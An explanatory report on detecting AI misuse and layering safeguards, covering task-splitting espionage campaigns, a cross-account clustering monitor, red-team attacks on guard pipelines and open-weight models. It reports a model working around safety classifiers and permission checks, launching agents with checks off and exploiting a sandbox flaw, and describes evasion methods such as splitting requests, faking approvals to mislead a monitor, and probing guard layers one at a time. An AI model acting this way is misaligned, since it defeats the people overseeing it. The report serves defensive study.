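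Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Real testers send the same requests, so each task looked legitimate on its own.

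Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work, at rates of several operations per second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It did not say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown.

Refusals can lead people to split up their requests. In one case from October 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT had refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests. The developer asked for components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere, but kept returning to the same code in new conversations, which suggested a continuing project. In another case, each account in a Korean-language cluster kept to one narrow technical job, so a separate memory for each account would have held only that job. Many of the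 accounts were active in the same short periods, and their work overlapped with published research on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions.

### Cases from 2026

Sometimes a whole conversation contains no sign of the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three-quarters of the supposed members. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app. The studio defrauded customers by telling them that every member was human and charging them to send messages, but neither the claim nor the charges appeared in the conversations.

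In a few sampled conversations, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Most of the accounts came through networks that resell access to AI models. Anthropic often finds such accounts through general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on anyone recognising a dating scam. Anthropic gave no start date for the operation.

A blocked prompt can also start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a mosquito-borne virus. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer its models. The platform's developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the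 requests that Claude would refuse. The classifier had worked as intended on each message, but it could not have revealed the platform or this rerouting.

Influence operations are hard to recognise for a similar reason. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that joined an American debate about data centres while hiding who was behind it. According to OpenAI, the accounts produced comments claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity prices, and a worried resident might ask for help writing the same comment.

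### What the reports leave out

A company can only describe the misuse it has found. Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which its automated safeguards or investigators had already identified. Such a study can show how detected attackers behave, but not what share of attackers get caught. If the number of bans doubles, misuse may have increased or detection may have improved. The study also cannot provide a false-positive rate, because its sample includes only offenders.

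The published cases are also a biased sample of the detected ones, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel. They probably make misuse look more elaborate than it usually is.

Some attackers may be invisible to the companies because they run models on their own machines. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that attackers would do this by 2026. Companies were still finding operations on their services in the autumn of that year, so not all attackers had switched, but any who had would not appear in the companies' reports.

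### A monitor that compares accounts as they work

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to detect attacks that are split into parts while they are still under way. Davis Brown also led a 2025 study of a defence that keeps a record of each user's suspicious prompts. An attacker can weaken that defence by opening more accounts.

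The researchers first built an attack to test against. One model is given the full aim and assigns narrow tasks to other agents, each in a fresh conversation. The monitor covers only those agents. On ten hard exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none alone but about 37% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that had not been told the purpose. The gain depended on the first model being weak. GLM-5, a stronger model, solved 90% both alone and with the disguised help.

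A standard monitor that read one agent's conversation at a time caught nearly all the attacks carried out in a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those distributed across several. It typically caught the single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, whereas the distributed attack could proceed through almost the whole break-in.

The new defence keeps this standard monitor as its first step and adds a shared memory:

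1. The standard monitor reads each new request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, *e*, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares *e* with the centre *c*<sub>j</sub> of each existing cluster of earlier requests, and picks the cluster with the largest product ⟨*e*, *c*<sub>j</sub>⟩. If even that product is below a set limit, the request starts a new cluster.
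4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, from any account, and discards duplicates.
5. If the new request is suspicious in itself, or if its cluster has built up enough evidence, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious related entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold and at least *k* earlier entries each exceed a minimum. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone.

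Suppose three accounts are planning Anna's surprise party. One asks for a birthday cake for Anna, one for chairs for Anna's birthday, and one for an excuse to keep Anna out until eight. The standard monitor scores the requests 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and refuses only at 0.8. If the requests fall into one cluster with a threshold of 1.2, their total of 1.3 exceeds it, and the language model reads them together. If the messages mention neither Anna nor a birthday, the cake and chair requests may land in different clusters, and then no cluster reaches the threshold.

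Clustering also saves time. Comparing a new request with a million earlier transcripts takes a million comparisons, but if those transcripts form 5,000 clusters, comparing it with the clusters takes only 5,000. The slow step, in which a language model reads the evidence, is rarely needed. For about 99% of traffic, the system added negligible delay.

### How much the shared memory helped

The researchers hid 50 distributed attacks in simulated traffic from coding agents and web assistants and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. Both systems used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

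| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering, range of settings | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

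The standard monitor did much better here than in the first experiment, perhaps because a single refusal anywhere in an attack now counted as catching it.

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor also caught attacks sooner. The paper's measure of detection time fell from 37.2 to 25.4 harmful steps, or by about 30%. Part of this gain comes from catching more attacks, because the researchers counted the full length of each missed attack as its detection time.

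Brown and colleagues report that the clustering monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The figures above show this only weakly. The clustering monitor caught 6 to 12 percentage points more attacks at the lower traffic level and about 11 more at the higher one, at different false-positive rates. Its effect on honest users is clearer. With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, the stricter clustering setting would refuse about 1,170 harmless conversations, less than half of the standard monitor's 2,450. However, harmful conversations are probably much rarer in a large provider's traffic than in this test.

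Those rates were also measured on mostly ordinary work, and the test's rules counted the hacking exercises as forbidden. The false-positive rate could be much higher among security professionals who do such exercises for training.

### What a determined attacker can still hide

Six red teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. Unlike a real attacker, they could see the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments.

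The researchers found that changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests over neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so they compared each request with a group of related clusters instead of one. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious entries.

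The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which red teamers spread a task over one conversation. It caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead the reviewing model with faked approvals and verdicts. The 18% it missed matters because a monitor that reads many users' text gives attackers more places to plant such material.

The researchers were surprised to find that the shared memory also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try variants of it, and the variants resemble one another even when they come from different accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens. Repetition can also expose automated attackers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, describes an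 automated attack that defeated leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI but set off so many flags that ordinary accounts would probably have faced bans. The institute therefore recommends monitoring traffic in batches.

An attacker who needs few requests and disguises each one thoroughly leaves much less to cluster. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Their monitor would also miss any parts that the attacker sent to another company's model or ran on a private machine.

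### Whose account is it?

The clustering monitor compares texts, so it doesn't require knowing which accounts belong to the same person. But bans depend on identity, and people replace accounts quickly. After Anthropic banned the operator of the virology platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the platform's development was running on consumer subscriptions under new identities.

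Larger operations keep accounts in reserve. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed three campaigns in which rival developers trained models on Claude's answers, and it counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across them. In a later campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the operators lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together.

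Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic can require them when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. But criminals can borrow or steal identities. The job fraudsters recruited people to lend their identities for background checks. Another group sent victims to lookalike verification sites, let them complete a real check for an online service, and took over the verified session.

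One account can also serve many people. A grant application for research on poxviruses reached Anthropic through an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer worked on the application for about an hour. A monitor that treats this history as one person's would combine strangers' requests into a plan that nobody had. Sharing an account also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of twelve honest customers independently had a 3% chance of triggering a review, their shared account would have a 31% chance.

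Attackers who use stolen keys can make the keys' owners look responsible. Developers connect their software to Claude with secret keys, and Anthropic found criminals who had stolen keys from its customers. One intruder used a stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist rotated between several stolen keys to blend in with the real owners' traffic. Each owner's history showed malicious activity, but banning the owner would have punished the victim of the theft.

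### Stored histories and suspicion by association

All of this monitoring requires records. Some business customers use services with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no content after answering. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. The virology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests, and those users continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology capabilities will require retaining some data and having evidence about users and their institutions.

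Investigators who read stored conversations also read those of bystanders. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, an engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company, sent messages containing private code and working passwords, with no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive them. An operator can limit this exposure by keeping only suspicious entries and deleting them after a while, but if it deletes them too soon, it will miss attackers who work slowly.

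When memory is shared across accounts, other people's behaviour can count against an honest user. Suppose thirty students each ask for help with the same exercise in breaking into a practice server. Their similar, mildly suspicious requests, spread over thirty accounts, would look much like a distributed attack. Brown and colleagues instruct their system's reviewing model to treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. They also instruct it not to refuse only because someone mentions such an exercise, and warn it that the policy may block legitimate defensive work. A refused student could not easily contest the decision, because the evidence would include other people's private conversations.

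A user may be innocent even when their account is correctly linked to a harmful operation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported on a Russian front organisation whose researchers in Latin America apparently did not know whom they worked for. If one of them had asked a chatbot for help with an interview, the request would have been sincere.

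Companies can avoid judging intent by enforcing a simpler rule. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. It banned the accounts of two scientists studying toxins for using Claude from regions where it is not available. The same rule applies to a scientist working on a painkiller.

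## Which other safeguards does a prompt filter need, and do the layers add up?

Many other safeguards, such as location-based bans, rely on something besides the message. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups safeguards by whether they limit what a model can do, shape how it behaves, detect and stop misuse, or control who has access. A prompt filter only detects misuse, and only from one message, so covering most of its gaps requires a different kind of safeguard.

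| Gap in a prompt filter | Safeguard that can help | What the safeguard can use |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose becomes clear only during the task | The model's own refusal training | The conversation, tool results and the model's plan |
| The harmful instruction is in an email or web page | Limits on the agent's tools and permissions | The action, whatever the reason for it |
| The agent is about to do something it cannot undo | Human confirmation | The user's knowledge of what they wanted |
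| Honest and malicious people send the same message | Identity-checked access | Evidence about who is asking |
| The parts arrive over days or weeks | Account enforcement | The account's history |
| A new technique gets past every layer | Rapid repair | An example of an attack that worked |

### How the other safeguards fail

A model can refuse halfway through a task, but it may not apply its judgement consistently in a long conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. New versions can also be worse at refusing than old ones. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI changed the point at which its GPT-6.2 models refuse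 high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. Operators that rely on a model's refusals therefore have to retest them with every release.

Limits on tools work even when nobody recognises the harm. If an agent can send email only to addresses that its user has approved, a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger will fail, however well the attacker disguises it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes a similar restriction on the agent's command-line tool, which has limited network access.

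But permission systems have bugs, and a capable agent may find them. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started other agents with the checks turned off. It did these things in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, while trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in, to read files elsewhere. Limits on tools also don't stop a user from acting on harmful text the model has written.

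Human confirmation helps against prompt injection, because users can recognize an action they never requested, such as forwarding their mailbox, but not against a malicious user, who will approve their own request. Even an honest supervisor may approve all of a harmful request split into several steps if each approval covers one ordinary step. People who approve dozens of routine actions a day may also stop reading them, which is a good reason to ask for confirmation only of irreversible actions.

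Identity checks let an operator answer two people differently when they send the same message. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Identity checks don't establish what someone will do with the answer. People also borrow and steal identities, and an honest researcher without an institution may find it hard to qualify.

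Account enforcement can act on a pattern that takes weeks to appear. But by then the user has some of the answers, and a banned user can return with a new account.

Developers can repair safeguards after an attack succeeds. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it added a classifier for the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only one technique, which someone had to discover first. Attacks that split a harmful request across several messages are harder to repair against, because the operator may want to allow every one of those messages.

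### When two layers miss the same attacks

Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both layers miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they still miss 10% together, and the second layer adds nothing. In general, when two layers have the same miss rate *m*, the share of attacks that both miss is

*m*<sup>2</sup> + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

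where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With *m* at 10%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

A shared blind spot produces this kind of correlation. Suppose 5% of attacks consist entirely of messages that look ordinary, so every prompt filter misses them. Suppose also that each filter misses 10% of all attacks, including these, and that the filters' errors on the other 95% are independent.

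| Layers | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| One prompt filter | 10% |
| Two prompt filters | 5.3% |
| Three prompt filters | 5.0% |
| Two prompt filters and a weak monitor that misses half of all attacks, independently of the filters | 2.6% |

The third filter stops almost no additional attacks, although it catches 90% of attacks by itself. The weak monitor catches only 50%, but it halves the number that get through because it can catch attacks that all the filters miss.

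Each layer can also add false alarms. If two layers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and either one can block a message, together they block between 1% and 2%. An operator can instead block a message only when both layers flag it, which keeps the false alarm rate at 1% or less. But an attack then succeeds whenever either layer misses it, which happens 19% of the time if each layer independently misses 10% of attacks.

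Layers can make the same errors because they were trained on similar examples or because they read the same text. Two guard models trained on the same public prompts will probably both do poorly on unfamiliar wording, and better data could fix that. But if both read only the latest message, better data cannot help when the evidence is outside that message. Adding a layer that uses a different source of evidence can help, as when Anthropic paired a classifier with a probe, which reads the model's internal activations.

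*Self-assessment* is another attempt to add a layer that makes different errors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation immediately after it replies. Claude states whether the conversation may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm it is, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so it does not simply repeat their errors.

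With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another automated judge, so they leave out any harm that both missed. Self-assessment may also fail in the same cases as the model's refusals, because a story that gets Claude to help might also lead it to rate the conversation as safe.

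### Testing a pipeline of guards

In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI and elsewhere tested how layers work together. In each pipeline, a guard model checked the prompt, the open model Qwen3-14B wrote a reply, and a guard model checked that reply. The researchers set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless prompts, which they acknowledge is too many for most applications.

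Even with this generous allowance, many pipelines built from existing guard models did badly against three known jailbreak methods. Most of these pipelines were especially weak on ClearHarm, a set of requests for help with catastrophic harm, the kind an operator would most want to block. Google's ShieldGemma was the best of the existing guards, but Gemma 2, the general-purpose model it was developed from, did better when the researchers gave it only instructions and a few examples. With Gemma 2 as the guard, none of the three methods succeeded on ClearHarm.

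An attack designed to defeat the layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, and on 33% when the researchers developed it without access to the target pipeline. The pipeline's perfect score against known methods was therefore poor evidence of how well it would block an attacker who had studied its design.

The 71% result assumes that the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues say users of Claude Opus 4's programming interface could do this. Knowing which layer blocked an attempt can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose that one wording in 100 gets past the first layer and, independently, one in 100 gets past the second. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who knows which layer blocked it can work on one layer at a time and may need only about 200, provided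 that the wording that gets past the first layer still works when combined with the wording that gets past the second.

An operator can make this harder by giving the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer blocks the request. Honest users then learn less about why they were refused. The 33% result suggests that hiding this information would not be enough against an attacker who can build a similar pipeline. Limiting repeated attempts from one account would help against an attacker who needs to experiment on the real system, but not against one who already has a finished attack.

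McKenzie and colleagues also hid the user's prompt from the guard that checked replies, because text that got past the first guard might also get past the second. Anthropic's exchange classifiers check the reply together with the prompt, because a coded reply may make no sense without it. Each design has the weakness that the other avoids, so an operator with enough computing power could run both.

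### What the leading developers run

Anthropic uses several of these layers for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 has a version of the probe-and-classifier cascade described earlier, trained to recognise harmful cybersecurity work. When the cascade flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. If the cascade flags an honest request by mistake, the user therefore still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. A malicious user also gets the older model's help, so the block withholds only the extra help Fable could have given.

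Anthropic also tries to separate attackers from defenders by the kind of code they submit. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This rule is rough, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people have harmless reasons to examine compiled programs.

The system card reports tests by three outside organisations, all on cybersecurity.

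| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, aimed at reproducing exploits for known flaws | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with the help of a weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 manual and automated prompts | No output that could serve as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 pieces of flawed code | Some inputs that demonstrated the flaws, which Anthropic allows, but no working exploits |
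| Gray Swan | An automated attacker asking 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

Trajectory Labs came closest to succeeding by splitting up its requests. In 10 of the 11 possible breaks they reported, the testers had divided the task into parts that looked defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 never received the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of the 10 sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, a less capable model supplied the crucial steps, in three cases by assembling an exploit from material Fable had written.

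Anthropic notes that these successes took a lot of manual work and each applied to only one task. It also expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, the misuse uplift is close to zero and the four sessions matter little. The natural way to check is to test the weaker model alone on the same tasks, but the system card does not report such a test. The targets were also publicly documented flaws, and a weaker model is more likely to know the missing steps for those than for newly discovered ones.

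OpenAI faces a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

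OpenAI also restricts access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them all. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) similarly lists trust-based access alongside safeguards in the model and the surrounding system.

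Safeguards can protect only the systems they run on. The attack on Hugging Face described earlier came from OpenAI's own agents during an evaluation. After retrospective tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, now covers a model's whole life, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and blocking and monitoring after release.

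Google uses probes in Gemini. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, it also keeps its most capable cybersecurity configurations behind a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. These companies therefore combine filters with a system that sorts users by how much the company knows about them.

### An operator with one guard model

A small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may have only a guard model in front of the programming interface (API). The underlying model still has its refusal training, and the provider may run its own classifiers on the traffic. But the company usually cannot read the model's internal activity, has no red team, and may have too few users to recognise an unusual pattern.

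The provider's strongest protections may also cover different harms from the ones a company is worried about. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies describes a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harms. The time also varied between providers, from about 30 minutes to five hours. These figures are from models of around 2025, but the reason for the gap probably still applies. Davies attributes most of the progress in safeguards to companies' investment in particular risks, not to more intelligent models. A company worried about fraud therefore can't assume that safeguards built for biological weapons will help.

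Some layers are easy for a small operator to add. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 through the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), and then with the one from its consumer site, Claude.ai. It left out the additional safeguards it applies in production.

| Test | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
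| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately throughout | 84% | 100% |

Anthropic's safety instructions cut unsafe replies to single requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, with few extra refusals. The 5.33% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because Anthropic counted as unsafe some replies that discouraged the harm but gave too much practical detail. A small company's instructions may also work less well than Anthropic's. Still, an operator that spends weeks choosing a guard model but sends requests without safety instructions is probably misdirecting its effort.

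A small operator also has an advantage over a general-purpose provider, because its product has a narrow purpose and it can block what falls outside that purpose. A furniture shop can have its chatbot refuse chemistry questions, and the operator of an agent that books meeting rooms can remove its ability to send files to outside addresses. Neither has to decide whether a user means harm, and the limits still apply when a request is spread over several turns.

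FAR.AI's results suggest that if the operator wants a separate classifier, it can try a general-purpose model given a few examples before buying a specialised guard. The operator would have to test this on its own traffic, because FAR.AI allowed far more false alarms than a shop could accept.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these layers can stop someone who uses a comparable model without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no company can monitor the conversation or ban the user. They can also undo the model's refusal training.

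According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found gaps of four to seven months for two recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An attacker may not have to remove any safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

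Attackers who can run the best open model can switch to it when a filter blocks them, so the filter can prevent only the misuse that the open model can't support. If the guarded model can complete 80% of a set of harmful tasks and the open one 60%, even a perfect filter lowers the share these attackers can complete by only 20 percentage points. As developers release stronger models, a filter can block misuse of their new abilities, but only for the few months until open models catch up.

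Supporters of filters argue that those months are valuable because security teams that get a new model's full abilities before attackers do can find and repair flaws first. The difference between models can be large enough for this to matter. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits in 98% of 250 trials, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5. The test ran without some of the browser's usual protections, so these are not success rates against real users.

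A head start helps only if fixes reach users in time. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That is a small part of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, although Epoch's researchers had skills that a novice lacks. Faster updates would have made a difference here, unlike a filter on a closed model.

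Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that powerful offensive abilities can no longer be limited to people with good intentions. If determined attackers use open models, a filter mostly affects honest customers.

Those customers do face real drawbacks. Mowshowitz complained in a June 2026 review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions sent users to the older model, and that they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests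 that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

An operator can also remove much of the burden on honest users without abandoning the filter. The case for filtering is strongest where the guarded model is much more capable than open models, defenders can make use of a few months' delay, and verified professionals have another way to get answers. The case is weak where an open model already gives the same help, because blocking those requests still places the full burden on honest users and prevents almost no harm.

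The argument from open models applies only to harm that an attacker can do with any capable model. A company's email agent has access to the company's mailbox, and downloading GLM-5.3 doesn't give an attacker that access. Someone trying to steal the company's email still has to get past the filter, the permission checks and whoever approves outgoing messages, although an open model might help them plan the attempt.
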